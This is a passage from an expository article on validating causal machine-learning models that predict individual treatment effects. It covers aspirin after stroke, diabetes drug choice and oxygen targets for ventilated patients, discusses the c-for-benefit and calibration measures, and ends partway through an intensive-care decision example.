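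Chen and colleagues looked for variation around this average. Their 17 methods included S-learners, T-learners and doubly robust learners built on various prediction algorithms, as well as causal forests, related tree methods and two neural networks. The models used characteristics that both trials recorded at the start, such as age, sex, blood pressure, level of consciousness and brain scan results. For the International Stroke Trial, the team added region, type of stroke and recent aspirin use.

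Internal validation tests a model on new patients from the same source as the training data. Chen and colleagues trained each model on a random two-thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the remaining third. For many of the methods, they repeated this 100 or 1,000 times with different random splits so that the result would not depend on a single split. They also trained models on the European patients in the International Stroke Trial and tested them on the non-European patients, and applied the random split to the two trials' combined data.

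External validation tests a model on patients from a different source. The team trained models on each trial and tested them on the other. Whenever they combined or compared the trials, they used death alone as the outcome, counting deaths within 14 days in one trial and within four weeks in the other.

If a model fails an external test, the cause may be the different dose, the different patients or the slightly different outcome. A random split within one trial rules out those explanations, so failing the internal test is more worrying.

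### Plausible predictions can still be wrong

Many studies of treatment-effect models go no further than showing how widely the predicted effects vary. All 17 methods predicted that the effect of aspirin would vary substantially between patients, with some benefiting and others getting no benefit or being harmed.

Chance alone can produce such variation. Suppose aspirin lowers every patient's risk of a bad outcome by the same 1.3 percentage points. In a training set of 12,000 patients, a subgroup containing a tenth of them has about 600 patients in each arm. If half of the subgroup has a bad outcome, the standard error of its estimated effect is 2.9 points. The estimate could easily fall between a benefit of 7 points and a harm of 4. A flexible algorithm that searches many such subgroups will find some that seem to benefit greatly and others that seem to be harmed.

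For most of the methods, the predictions varied by the same amount in the test patients as in the training patients, but this is no more reassuring. A random split produces two similar sets of patients, so any fixed formula, even one that predicts benefit for everyone born in an even-numbered month, will give both sets about the same distribution of predictions.

Feuerriegel and colleagues' warning about accurate outcome predictions also applies here. In these trials, even a T-learner based on simple logistic regression predicted outcomes well. But when a treatment has a small effect, small errors in the two predicted risks can add up to more than the effect itself. Suppose a patient's true risk is 60% without aspirin and 59% with it, and a T-learner predicts 61% and 58%. Each prediction is off by only one point, which most teams would consider excellent, but the predicted benefit is three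 times the true benefit.

### Discrimination: the c-for-benefit

A test of the effects themselves has to compare treated with untreated patients. The c-for-benefit does this with matched pairs and measures discrimination for benefit, which is how well a model ranks patients by how much they gain. An analyst pairs each treated patient with a similar untreated one. The observed effect in a pair is the treated patient's outcome minus the untreated patient's outcome, so it can only be a benefit, a harm or no difference. Here is an invented example with four pairs:

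| Pair | Predicted effect on risk | Treated patient | Untreated patient | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 points | Survived | Died | Benefit |
| B | −3 points | Survived | Survived | None |
| C | −1 point | Survived | Died | Benefit |
| D | +2 points | Died | Survived | Harm |

The analyst then compares every pair with every other pair. *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* defines a comparison as concordant if the pair with the better observed effect also has the better predicted effect, and discordant if it has the worse predicted effect. A comparison between pairs with the same observed effect provides no information. In the example, A and C are tied, B and C are discordant, and the other four comparisons are concordant, so the c-for-benefit is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

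An observed benefit in a pair does not prove that the drug helped, because the two patients are different people and the untreated one might have died with aspirin too. This randomness keeps the c-for-benefit low even for a good model.

Chen and colleagues also used a variant of the c-for-benefit, the model-based concordance probability for benefit, which replaces observed outcomes with predicted ones. It changed much less between the training and test data. For the T-learner based on logistic regression, it went from 0.553 to 0.551, while the ordinary c-for-benefit fell from 0.541 to 0.502. Because the variant relies on predicted outcomes, its stability is weak evidence that the model ranked new patients correctly.

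### Calibration: comparing predicted and observed effects

A model can rank patients correctly and still be wrong about how much treatment helps them. Calibration for benefit measures how closely predicted effects match observed ones. An analyst sorts patients into groups by predicted effect, then compares the average prediction in each group with the difference in outcomes between its treated and untreated patients. In a randomized trial, this difference is a fair estimate of the group's treatment effect.

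The calibration-based pseudo R-squared summarizes the comparison in one number:

pseudo R² = 1 − (weighted gap between predicted and observed group effects) / (weighted gap between overall and observed group effects)

The gaps are absolute differences, and each group's weight is its share of the patients. A score of 1 means the predictions match the observed effects exactly. A score of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the trial's average effect for every patient, and a negative score means it does worse.

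Suppose a model sorts patients into three equal groups:

| Group | Predicted effect | Observed effect | Gap from prediction | Gap from overall effect of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 points | −2 points | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 point | −1 point | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +4 points | 0 points | 4 | 1 |

The average gap is 8/3 for the model and 2/3 for the overall effect, so the score is 1 − 4 = −3. The model ranks the three groups correctly, and its average prediction of −1 is exactly right, but it exaggerates the differences between groups fivefold. It would also show doctors a prediction of harm for the third group, on which aspirin has no effect.

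### What happened in new patients

The table shows results for seven of the methods on data from the International Stroke Trial, split at random. The outcome was death or dependency at six months. BART adds up many small decision trees. An X-learner first estimates the missing outcomes in each treatment group, then combines the resulting effects. GANITE is one of the neural networks.

| Method | c-for-benefit, training | c-for-benefit, test | Pseudo R², training | Pseudo R², test |
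|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner, random forest | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.245 | −5.855 |
| S-learner, logistic regression | 0.507 | 0.496 | 0.144 | −0.641 |
| T-learner, logistic regression | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.685 | −1.701 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| GANITE | 0.519 | 0.512 | −0.647 | −1.870 |
| X-learner, BART | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.430 | 0.426 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.062 | −0.014 |

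The T-learner based on random forests overfitted severely, meaning that it learned chance patterns that do not recur in new patients. A random forest can nearly reproduce the outcomes in its training data. If a treated woman in those data died, the forest for treated patients learned from her death and predicts a high risk for her. The forest for untreated patients never used her record and predicts a more ordinary risk. The difference between the two predictions makes aspirin look harmful to her, and her death seems to confirm it. A hospital that saw only the training score of 0.972 would think the model almost perfect, but it ranked new patients by benefit no better than chance.

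Simpler methods overfitted less, but they also did poorly at predicting which patients would benefit more. Across all 17 methods, the c-for-benefit in the test patients ranged from 0.491 to 0.524. Bayesian causal forest had the highest score and was perfectly stable, but 0.524 is barely better than chance. Its pseudo R-squared was close to zero in both sets of patients, so it did about as well as predicting the average effect for every patient.

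The pseudo R-squared of the X-learner with BART hardly changed, but this apparent success looks like luck. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the same method's pseudo R-squared fell from 0.592 to −2.660 in the Chinese trial. One of the neural networks scored 0.492 when trained on the International Stroke Trial and tested on the Chinese one, but −3.190 when the trials were swapped.

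The two internal tests on single trials, the test on the merged data and the two external tests produced 74 pseudo R-squared scores in test patients. Only seven were above zero, each from a different method, so no method beat the average effect more than once. With so many attempts, we would expect a few good scores even if none of the methods worked. A team that tried only one method on one dataset could easily have published a lucky score.

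### Was there anything to find?

Aspirin may work about equally well in everyone, in which case no method could have found real differences, and the results would be little guide to how these methods perform with other drugs. Some models for other treatments, such as diabetes drugs, have passed validation in new patients.

Aspirin's absolute effect probably varies between patients, because a constant relative effect lowers some risks more than others, as in the example from Hoogland and colleagues. But the variation could be very small. If aspirin lowers a 50% risk by 1.3 percentage points, the same change in the odds lowers a 90% risk by about 0.5 points, so a model would have to detect a difference of less than one point.

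Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that the variation is larger. Among people who have had a stroke or a brief warning stroke, aspirin seems to block platelets less well in postmenopausal women than in men. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because an effect on platelets may not make much difference to death or disability.

The trials may also have been too small. Suppose aspirin lowers the risk by 2.6 points in half of patients and does nothing for the other half. With 18,000 patients and an overall risk of about 50%, the standard error of the difference in effect between the halves is 1.5 points. Even if the researchers knew in advance which patients would benefit, a statistical test would detect the difference only about four times in ten. The models also had to identify those patients, using two-thirds of the data.

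A c-for-benefit near 0.5 is not strong evidence against a method, because even a model that knows every patient's true τ(x) can score close to that. *Evaluating the influence of treatment-effect heterogeneity on discrimination* (Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues, 2026) calculated the highest scores such a model could reach in 20 invented populations. In one, where the effects averaged zero with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, the highest score was only 0.537. The effects of aspirin probably vary less than that, so the best possible score in these trials may be even closer to 0.5.

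If aspirin works almost equally well in everyone, that can explain why the methods found no useful differences between patients. But an accurate model should then predict almost the same effect for everyone and have a pseudo R-squared of about zero. Many of the methods instead predicted large differences that did not exist, and their scores were negative. A score of −5.855 means that the model's predictions missed the observed group effects by nearly seven times as much as the average effect did.

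It also makes the more cautious methods look better. Causal forests use separate parts of the data to form groups and to estimate effects, and Bayesian causal forests shrink differences in effect unless the data support them. Both scored close to zero in the internal tests, which may be about as well as any method could do. Both did worse across trials, where the causal forest scored −1.374 in the Chinese patients and the Bayesian version scored −1.839 in the international ones.

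### Simulated patients

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated data, where they knew each patient's true effect. They created 20,000 patients with 20 characteristics and used a logistic formula in which some characteristics changed the effect of treatment. T-learners based on logistic regression estimated the effects accurately, as did a few similar methods. Causal forests and the random-forest T-learner did poorly. In the test data, plots of predicted against observed effects showed discrepancies only for the methods that did poorly.

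The simulations show that the validation can detect a good model, and that a trial of this size can be large enough if the effects vary sufficiently. But they favoured logistic regression because the team generated the data with a logistic formula, and nobody knows the correct formula for real patients.

In another simulation, the models could use only six characteristics that had little influence on the treatment effect, and even the logistic methods failed. The real trials may have had the same problem. They recorded what doctors could easily collect when a patient arrived, which may not have included the characteristics that change aspirin's effect. No algorithm would fix that, but clinicians could suggest what to measure in the next trial.

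The 2025 version of the study suggests that the methods failed because of overfitting or flaws in the models' design, while the 2026 version points to the assumptions the models need. Overfitting seems the better explanation for the failures in the internal tests, because randomization satisfies the assumptions of overlap and no hidden confounding, and the methods with the most flexible algorithms showed the largest drops in performance between training and test patients.

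### The harm of withholding aspirin

If a hospital acted on these predictions, some patients would miss out on a treatment that works. Suppose aspirin prevents 13 cases of death or dependency per 1,000 patients and helps everyone equally, but a model wrongly predicts harm for 30% of patients. Withholding aspirin from those 300 patients would leave about four more people dead or dependent than treating everyone. Chen and colleagues warn more generally that personalized advice based on noise can do worse than the ordinary guideline.

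A doctor would have difficulty catching this kind of error. Doctors can recognize a patient who should not take aspirin, for example because of a bleeding disorder, and overrule software that recommends it. But when the software predicts that aspirin will harm a patient with no such problem, the doctor may not be able to tell whether the model has found a real pattern or a chance one. A validation team with trial data can tell much more easily, by testing the model on patients it was not trained on.

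### Problems with the measures

Besides having a low ceiling, the c-for-benefit is not a proper scoring rule, as Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023) show in *Methodological concerns about “concordance-statistic for benefit” as a measure of discrimination*. With a proper scoring rule, no set of predictions has a better expected score than the true effects. The c-for-benefit lacks that guarantee, so a team that picks the model with the highest value could pick the wrong one.

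The result also depends on how the analyst pairs patients. The analyst can match them on their characteristics or on their predicted benefit, and *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* warns that the two methods may estimate different quantities. Two teams could therefore report different scores for the same model and data. According to *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices*, a pair of survival times counts as showing no benefit if the patient with the shorter follow-up left the study before having the event, even though the true difference is unknown.

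A model with a low score can still be useful. In the population where Bouvier and colleagues found a maximum score of 0.537, treating only the patients with a positive effect would produce about two more good outcomes per 100 patients than treating the same number at random. That is more than aspirin's average benefit after a stroke. This model would fail a fixed pass mark such as 0.6.

The concentration of benefit, which is meant to show how unevenly a treatment's benefit is spread, can also mislead. It reached its maximum of 1 in the same population, and Bouvier and colleagues found that this happens whenever the average effect is zero, however little the effects vary. They conclude that the choice of measure affects how a model is judged, so a validation team should report more than one. For example, *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, a study of a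 kidney disease, reports the c-for-benefit alongside calibration and a curve of the average treatment effect among the patients the model ranks highest.

Calibration has a different problem, because the result can change with the number of groups. Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026), in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, propose a test that needs no groups. The analyst sorts all n patients from the smallest predicted benefit to the largest and calculates a running error after each patient k:

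C(k) = [k × (risk in untreated − risk in treated among the first k patients) − sum of their predicted benefits] / n

If the model is well calibrated, the running error wanders randomly around zero. In the earlier example with three groups, the predicted benefits in this order are −4, 1 and 6 points, and the observed benefits are 0, 1 and 2. The running error rises to 1.3 points after the first group, stays there through the second and falls back to zero after the third. A rise followed by a fall is typical of an overfitted model, which underestimates small benefits and overestimates large ones. The test calculates how often the running error would stray that far by chance.

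Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrate it with GUSTO-I, a trial of two clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. They fitted one model to all 13,342 patients from outside the United States and another, using the same regression formula, to a random tenth of them, then tested both on 17,168 American patients. The largest running error was 0.7 percentage points for the model fitted to all the patients (p = 0.06) and 3.3 points for the model fitted to a tenth of them (p < 0.0001). The formula was simple, letting the relative effect vary only with age and sex, but about 1,300 patients were still too few to fit it reliably.

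A small test set can hide such problems. When Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested the first model on only a tenth of the American patients, its largest running error grew to 1.8 points, but the p-value rose to 0.54. In their simulations, the test worked well with 10,000 patients, detected only large errors with 2,500 and had little power with 500. They warn against treating a high p-value in a modest sample as evidence of good calibration. The method covers only yes-or-no outcomes in randomized trials, so a hospital cannot yet use it to check a model against its own routine records.

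## Diabetes drugs and oxygen targets: models that held up in new patients

The aspirin models failed on new patients, but some models for other treatments have passed similar tests. Two of them help doctors choose drugs for type 2 diabetes, and a third estimates how much oxygen patients on ventilators should receive. The evidence is much stronger for the diabetes models than for the oxygen model.

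### Choosing between two diabetes drugs

Many people with type 2 diabetes need a second drug after metformin, the usual first treatment. Two common choices are SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine, and DPP-4 inhibitors, which strengthen the body's insulin response. Doctors judge the result by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. In clinical trials, researchers often treat 3 mmol/mol as the smallest difference in HbA1c that matters.

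In *Comparison of causal forest and regression-based approaches to evaluate treatment effect heterogeneity* (2023), Venkatasubramaniam, Mateen and colleagues trained two models on data from 1,428 participants in two randomized trials. After six months, HbA1c averaged 53.0 mmol/mol on the SGLT2 inhibitor canagliflozin and 54.1 on the DPP-4 inhibitor sitagliptin. Both models used the same 11 patient characteristics, including age, sex, body mass index, kidney function and HbA1c before treatment. One was a causal forest of 5,000 trees, and the other was a penalized regression, which lets every characteristic alter the drugs' relative effect but shrinks the estimated differences to reduce overfitting.

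The team then tested both models on 18,741 patients in UK general practice, of whom 11,682 had started a DPP-4 inhibitor and 7,059 an SGLT2 inhibitor. They grouped the patients by predicted benefit and compared HbA1c on the two drugs within each group, adjusting for recorded differences between the patients. The table gives the results in mmol/mol, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predicted benefit | Regression: patients | Regression: observed benefit | Causal forest: patients | Causal forest: observed benefit |
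|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLT2 better by 10 or more | 1,173 | 10.7 (8.4 to 13.0) | 0 | – |
| SGLT2 better by 5 to 10 | 4,503 | 7.6 (6.6 to 8.6) | 2,175 | 8.7 (7.3 to 10.0) |
| SGLT2 better by 3 to 5 | 3,517 | 5.0 (4.0 to 5.9) | 8,676 | 6.0 (5.3 to 6.6) |
| SGLT2 better by 0 to 3 | 6,128 | 2.3 (1.6 to 3.0) | 7,838 | 1.1 (0.4 to 1.7) |
| DPP-4 better by 0 to 3 | 2,972 | 0.0 (−1.0 to 1.1) | 52 | 10.3 (−8.6 to 29.3) |
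| DPP-4 better by 3 or more | 448 | 2.9 (−0.6 to 6.5) | 0 | – |

(The article's text and table disagree about the sizes of the regression groups. The text puts 687 patients in the top group, with an observed benefit of 11.0.)

The regression did better than the causal forest. Wherever it predicted that the SGLT2 inhibitor would work better, the observed benefit was within the predicted range or at its edge. The causal forest ranked patients in a sensible order but underestimated how much their benefits differed. It did not predict a benefit of 10 mmol/mol or more for any patient, although the regression identified a group whose observed benefit was that large.

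The aspirin models mostly made the opposite mistake, exaggerating the differences. A causal forest splits its data, which makes its estimates more cautious but may leave it too little to learn from when there are only 1,428 participants. That caution was useful in the aspirin trials, where there was little variation to find, but it was a drawback here. Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues advise researchers to compare a causal forest with standard regression rather than rely on it alone. One comparison with one outcome does not show that regression is generally better.

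The evidence that the regression can identify patients who do better on DPP-4 inhibitors is weak. The paper concludes that the model identified these patients reliably, but both intervals include zero. Among all 3,420 patients for whom the regression predicted a greater benefit from a DPP-4 inhibitor, the observed benefit was only 0.3 mmol/mol (−0.7 to 1.3). For most of these patients, the two drugs seem to lower blood sugar about equally, so a doctor can choose between them on other grounds.

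### Extending the choice to five drug classes

*A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing* (Dennis, Young and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to GLP-1 receptor agonists, sulfonylureas and thiazolidinediones. Several members of the team had also worked on the earlier study. They trained a penalized regression on 100,107 occasions when a patient in England started one of the five types of drug. The model predicts HbA1c after 12 months on each type from nine characteristics: age, sex, duration of diabetes, HbA1c, body mass index, kidney function, two cholesterol measurements and a liver enzyme.

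Dennis and colleagues tested the model in routine records by matching patients who had started the drug it predicted would work best for them to similar patients who had started another. They tested it in regions left out of the training data and in a later period. They also used data from three randomized trials, including TriMaster, in which each participant took three of the drugs in random order.

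| Test | Size | Predicted benefit (mmol/mol) | Observed benefit (mmol/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions of England | 12,373 matched pairs | 5.3 | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.7) |
| Later period | 4,841 matched pairs | 5.2 | 5.0 (4.3 to 5.6) |
| TriMaster | 1,063 comparisons between drugs | 2.3 | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4) |

TriMaster comes unusually close to showing both potential outcomes, because the same patients tried each drug. But the measurements were taken months apart, so part of any difference could come from changes in diet or from chance.

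All the drugs lowered HbA1c more in the trials than the model had predicted, probably because trial participants take their medicines more reliably. Dennis and colleagues therefore adjusted the model's average predictions before comparing them with the trial results. The adjustment did not change how a patient's characteristics affected the predicted differences between drugs, so the trials were a better test of how those differences vary between patients than of each drug's average effect.

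The trials also did not cover the drugs that the model recommended most often. GLP-1 receptor agonists had the best prediction in 33.4% of cases (71.9% for women and 9.3% for men). Dennis and colleagues could not obtain data from a trial comparing these drugs with the others, but they cite trials of one GLP-1 drug, liraglutide, that also found a larger effect in women. *Phenotype-based targeted treatment of SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists*, which describes an earlier two-drug model, also reports that few trials had compared the two classes directly, and its authors knew of none whose data they could use.

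Only 15.2% of patients had started the drug that the model predicted would work best, although this share rose to 17.8% from 2019 onwards. Choosing among the five classes at random would give 20%. Doctors also had to consider side effects, cost, other diseases and the guidelines of the time, so these figures don't mean that they chose badly. In many cases, the best drug's predicted result was also only slightly better than the next. One drug was predicted to beat all the others by at least 3 mmol/mol in just 23.6% of cases.

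Diabetes on the Net's *Predicting optimal drug choice for glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* reports that the developers have already made the model available to clinicians as an online calculator. The published validation did not test whether patients do better when their doctors use it. Dennis and colleagues write that a clinical trial would further support the calculator's use, but note that developers have rarely run one before releasing a prediction model.

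The model is also limited for newer drugs. Its training data contained too few patients on semaglutide and none on tirzepatide, so it will probably need recalibration before it can include tirzepatide or injected semaglutide. A doctor considering either drug cannot simply use the predictions for older GLP-1 drugs.

### Oxygen for patients on ventilators

Too little or too much oxygen can harm patients on a ventilator. Doctors set a target for oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, and adjust the supply to reach it. Several trials had found no average difference in survival between lower and higher targets.

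Buell, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*, looked for patients who might benefit from a lower or a higher oxygen target. They trained their model on 1,682 patients in PILOT, a trial at one US hospital that compared targets of about 90% and 98%. They tried six algorithms on the PILOT data and chose one that combines many decision trees. They then tested the model on 965 patients in ICU-ROX, a trial in Australia and New Zealand that compared cautious oxygen use with usual care.

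For individual patients in ICU-ROX, the model's predictions ranged from a 27.2-point reduction in the risk of death within 28 days with the lower target to a 34.4-point increase. Patients in the third predicted to benefit most from the lower target were older and more often had a brain injury. Those in the third predicted to benefit most from the higher target more often had sepsis and tended to have a faster heart rate. Buell and colleagues then compared deaths in the trial's two arms within each third:

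| Prediction | Deaths with lower target | Deaths with higher target | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower target better | 32.7% | 38.9% | −6.1 (−16.5 to 4.3) |
| Little difference | 28.7% | 28.5% | 0.2 (−9.6 to 10.0) |
| Higher target better | 32.9% | 19.9% | 13.0 (3.5 to 22.6) |

The pattern matches the predictions, and a test for differences between the thirds was significant (p = 0.02). Both trials were randomized, so hidden confounding is unlikely to explain it. But the interval for patients predicted to benefit from the lower target includes some harm, so the evidence is stronger for the higher target. The c-for-benefit was 0.55 (0.50 to 0.60), only a little better than chance. The observed effects are averages over more than 300 patients, so they don't confirm any individual prediction of a 27- or 34-point effect.

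The model performed less well when the team trained it on ICU-ROX and tested it on PILOT. They attribute this to ICU-ROX having fewer patients, which is plausible, but the weaker performance also suggests that the result depends on which trial supplied the training data.

Buell and colleagues estimate that mortality would have been 6.4 percentage points lower (1.9 to 10.9) if every patient had received the recommended target instead of a randomly assigned one. But that figure appears to be the difference between patients who received the recommended target and those who received the other target. About half of the trial's patients had already received the recommended one. Based on the table, mortality would have been about 27% if everyone had received it, about 3 points below the actual 30.2%.

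Even 3 points would save many lives. UChicago Medicine's *Personalized oxygenation could improve outcomes for patients on ventilators* quotes an editorial by Derek Angus, a critical care specialist, who wrote that the consequences would be "staggering" if the results were "true and generalizable". Another trial was needed to test both conditions.

### What the later oxygen trials have found

UK-ROX made it possible to test the model on far more patients. *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (Martin, Gould and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's results for 16,500 patients in 97 UK intensive care units. Within 90 days, 35.4% of patients with a 90% saturation target had died, compared with 34.9% of those receiving usual care. The adjusted difference was 0.7 percentage points (−0.7 to 2.0). *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated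 Patients (OXY-BREATHES)*, which combined nine trials with 20,447 patients, also found no clear average difference (risk ratio 1.01, 0.94 to 1.09).

These averages do not contradict the oxygen model, which predicts that benefits in some patients will roughly cancel out harms in others. The subgroup results are more relevant, and UK-ROX found no significant difference in the effect of oxygen between patients with sepsis, patients with different kinds of brain injury and the rest. Martin and colleagues write that the direction of the result in sepsis was consistent with Buell's model, but this is weak support because the difference was not significant.

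A diagnosis is also a poor substitute for the model's prediction. Only 43 of the 321 ICU-ROX patients in the group predicted to benefit from more oxygen had sepsis. The model relied most on blood pressure, heart rate, age and carbon dioxide in the blood. To test the model properly, researchers would have to calculate a prediction for each UK-ROX patient and compare the two trial arms within the resulting groups. Martin and colleagues planned a machine-learning analysis of differences between patients but left it for a separate report.

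An effect may be hard to detect in that analysis because the two arms received fairly similar amounts of oxygen. According to *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study*, their average saturation differed by only about two percentage points. Doctors also kept 6,589 patients out of the trial for clinical reasons, and the target may have mattered most for some of them.

Mega-ROX, a larger trial with a planned 40,000 patients, compares a low oxygen target with a deliberately generous oxygen supply. It was still enrolling when an intensive care clinician wrote The Bottom Line's appraisal, *UK-ROX Trial*. The published UK-ROX results have neither confirmed nor refuted the oxygen model.

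### Why blood sugar is easier to predict than death

A follow-up test measures how far a diabetes patient's HbA1c has changed, while the outcome for a patient on a ventilator is recorded only as death or survival. In the diabetes trials, the regression's predictions of HbA1c were typically off by about 8 mmol/mol. With that much scatter, researchers need about 40 patients on each drug for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 mmol/mol. For the same chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 30% to 25%, they need about 1,250 patients in each arm. A model needs even more data because it has to find differences in effect between groups of patients.

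Biology also makes the diabetes predictions easier to check. SGLT2 inhibitors remove glucose through the kidneys, so they should work better in patients with high blood sugar and good kidney function, and the five-drug model predicts that they do. Thiazolidinediones act on fat tissue under the skin, which may explain why they work relatively well in women and in people with a higher body mass index. Doctors could recognize a prediction that contradicted these mechanisms. For oxygen, there are biological reasons to worry about both low and high targets, but they do not clearly show which patients need which target.

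The diabetes models need only a few patient characteristics, most of which are stable between appointments. The oxygen model used the last readings before patients entered the trial, but heart rate and blood pressure in intensive care can change within minutes, so its advice might change if a doctor entered new readings an hour later.

The three models also used randomized data in different places:

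| Model | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Two diabetes drugs | Randomized trials | Routine records |
| Five diabetes drugs | Routine records | Routine records and randomized trials |
| Oxygen target | Randomized trial | Randomized trial |

The oxygen model has the best protection against confounding, but its estimates are the least precise. The five-drug model was trained on the most data, but doctors chose those patients' treatments for their own reasons, so its estimates are more open to confounding.

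### When the records share the same bias

As with the AI Clinician, a test in new records can miss confounding that also affected the training data. Suppose drug A truly lowers HbA1c by 2 mmol/mol more than drug B. On either drug, patients who often forget their tablets end up with HbA1c 6 mmol/mol higher than other patients, and the records do not show who they are. If they make up 10% of patients on drug A and 60% of those on drug B, drug A will appear to lower HbA1c by 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 mmol/mol more than drug B.

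A model trained on these records will predict a benefit of 5. If doctors in other regions prescribe in the same way, a test there will also find a benefit of 5, so the model will look perfectly calibrated. Only a randomized trial would reveal the true difference of 2. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their records did not show whether patients took their medicines. TriMaster is therefore stronger evidence for their model than the two larger tests in England, although adjusting the average predictions could have hidden a bias that was the same for every patient.

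The two-drug model is less vulnerable to confounding because it learned from randomized trials. Confounding in the general practice records could still distort the observed benefits, but it would make a wrong model look right only if the distortion resembled the trial-based predictions. Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues obtained similar results when they reweighted patients to account for how doctors chose the drugs, and when they restricted the test to patients starting their second diabetes drug, but they could not rule out unmeasured confounding.

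Missing data could also introduce bias. The general practice test left out 14,930 patients without a follow-up HbA1c result and 8,136 without other measurements, together more than the 18,741 who remained. Reweighting to account for missing follow-up results made little difference, but it corrects only for recorded reasons why those results were missing.

### What a blood sugar result leaves out

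HbA1c is a surrogate outcome, a stand-in for outcomes that matter more to patients, such as blindness, kidney failure or a heart attack. Lowering blood sugar reduces some complications of diabetes, but two drugs with the same effect on HbA1c can affect the heart and kidneys differently.

Dennis and colleagues compared five-year outcomes in patients who had started the predicted best drug and matched patients who had started another. The first group had lower rates of serious heart problems and strokes (adjusted hazard ratio 0.85, 0.76 to 0.95) and of worsening kidney disease (0.71, 0.64 to 0.79). Death rates were similar (0.95, 0.83 to 1.09).

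These results do not show that choosing a drug by its predicted effect on HbA1c protects the heart or kidneys. In 62.4% of cases, the predicted best drug was an SGLT2 inhibitor or a GLP-1 receptor agonist, and both can protect these organs in ways other than lowering blood sugar. Dennis and colleagues consider this the main explanation for the benefit. Giving one of these drugs to everyone might have produced the same benefit. There was no evidence that the predicted best drug reduced heart problems in patients with no history of heart disease or stroke.

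The two goals can also conflict. For men, the model most often predicts that a sulfonylurea will lower HbA1c the most. If such a man has heart failure, guidelines favour an SGLT2 inhibitor for its effect on the heart. A doctor who followed only the blood sugar ranking could give him the wrong drug.

The prediction also leaves out side effects. The HbA1c results in routine records came from patients who were still taking the drug, so they excluded anyone who stopped after a few weeks because of nausea. The developers examined this separately in *Evaluating prediction of short‐term tolerability of five type 2 diabetes drug classes* (Cardoso, Young and colleagues, 2025). Patients may also prefer a tablet with a slightly smaller effect to an injected GLP-1 drug.

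The oxygen model has less of this problem because it predicts death itself. But a family cannot tell from 28-day survival whether a patient with a brain injury will recover well enough to live independently.

### What the doctor can conclude

Suppose the two-drug regression predicts that an SGLT2 inhibitor will lower a patient's HbA1c by 12 mmol/mol more than a DPP-4 inhibitor. The doctor can tell the patient that, among similar people who stayed on treatment, HbA1c was about 11 mmol/mol lower on the SGLT2 inhibitor, though the difference for this patient may be larger or smaller. That is a good reason to prefer the SGLT2 inhibitor if blood sugar is the main concern and nothing else rules it out. If the model slightly favours the DPP-4 inhibitor, the doctor should treat the two drugs as equal for blood sugar.

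With the five-drug calculator, the size of the predicted difference between drugs matters more than which drug ranks first. A predicted advantage of 1 mmol/mol should count for little against a side effect or a dislike of injections. An advantage of 8 mmol/mol is worth discussing, with somewhat more confidence if the comparison does not involve a GLP-1 drug. The doctor should first rule out any drug that is unsuitable for the patient and consider whether heart or kidney disease should decide the choice. If the chosen drug works poorly, a blood test a few months later will usually show it, and the patient can switch. This makes a wrong prediction easier to correct than in intensive care.

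The oxygen model does not yet justify changing a patient's target. A doctor can conclude that patients may differ in how much oxygen they need, and that a low target might harm some of them. But if the model predicts a 20-point benefit from a higher target, the doctor has no good evidence that the true benefit is close to that. Buell and colleagues call for a prospective trial of individualized targets. Until one shows a benefit, the prediction is a reason to enrol the patient in such a trial. If none is available, it makes sense to follow the unit's usual practice.

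## Intensive care admission: when the doctor's intention adds information

Information known to doctors but missing from the records biases a treatment-effect model, though it could also improve decisions about future patients. *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) suggests a simple way to use it. The doctor enters what they intend to do before the software gives advice, and the software treats that intention as one more patient characteristic.

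Suppose doctors send frail patients to intensive care, but the records the software uses do not include frailty. If a doctor says they would admit a patient, that answer gives the software some information about how frail the patient is. Stensrud and colleagues prove that the best rule using this answer does at least as well on average as the best rule based on the records alone, and at least as well as doctors deciding alone.

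### Combining the records with the intention

Let D be 1 if the doctor intends to treat the patient and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. For each profile x, the records-only rule assigns the treatment w with the higher expected survival, E[Y(w) | X = x]. The combined rule assigns the treatment with the higher E[Y(w) | X = x, D = d].

In an invented example, half the patients are of type 1 and half of type 2, and doctors intend to treat half of each type:

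| Patients | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, doctor would treat | 80% | 50% |
| Type 1, doctor would not treat | 40% | 60% |
| Type 2, doctor would treat | 70% | 60% |
| Type 2, doctor would not treat | 70% | 60% |

In type 1, doctors notice something missing from the records and choose correctly for both groups. In type 2, their choice is unrelated to who benefits, and every patient of this type would do better with treatment. The records-only rule treats everyone, because average survival in type 1 is 60% with treatment and 55% without it.

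| Rule | Survival in type 1 | Survival in type 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only (treat everyone) | 60% | 70% | 65% |
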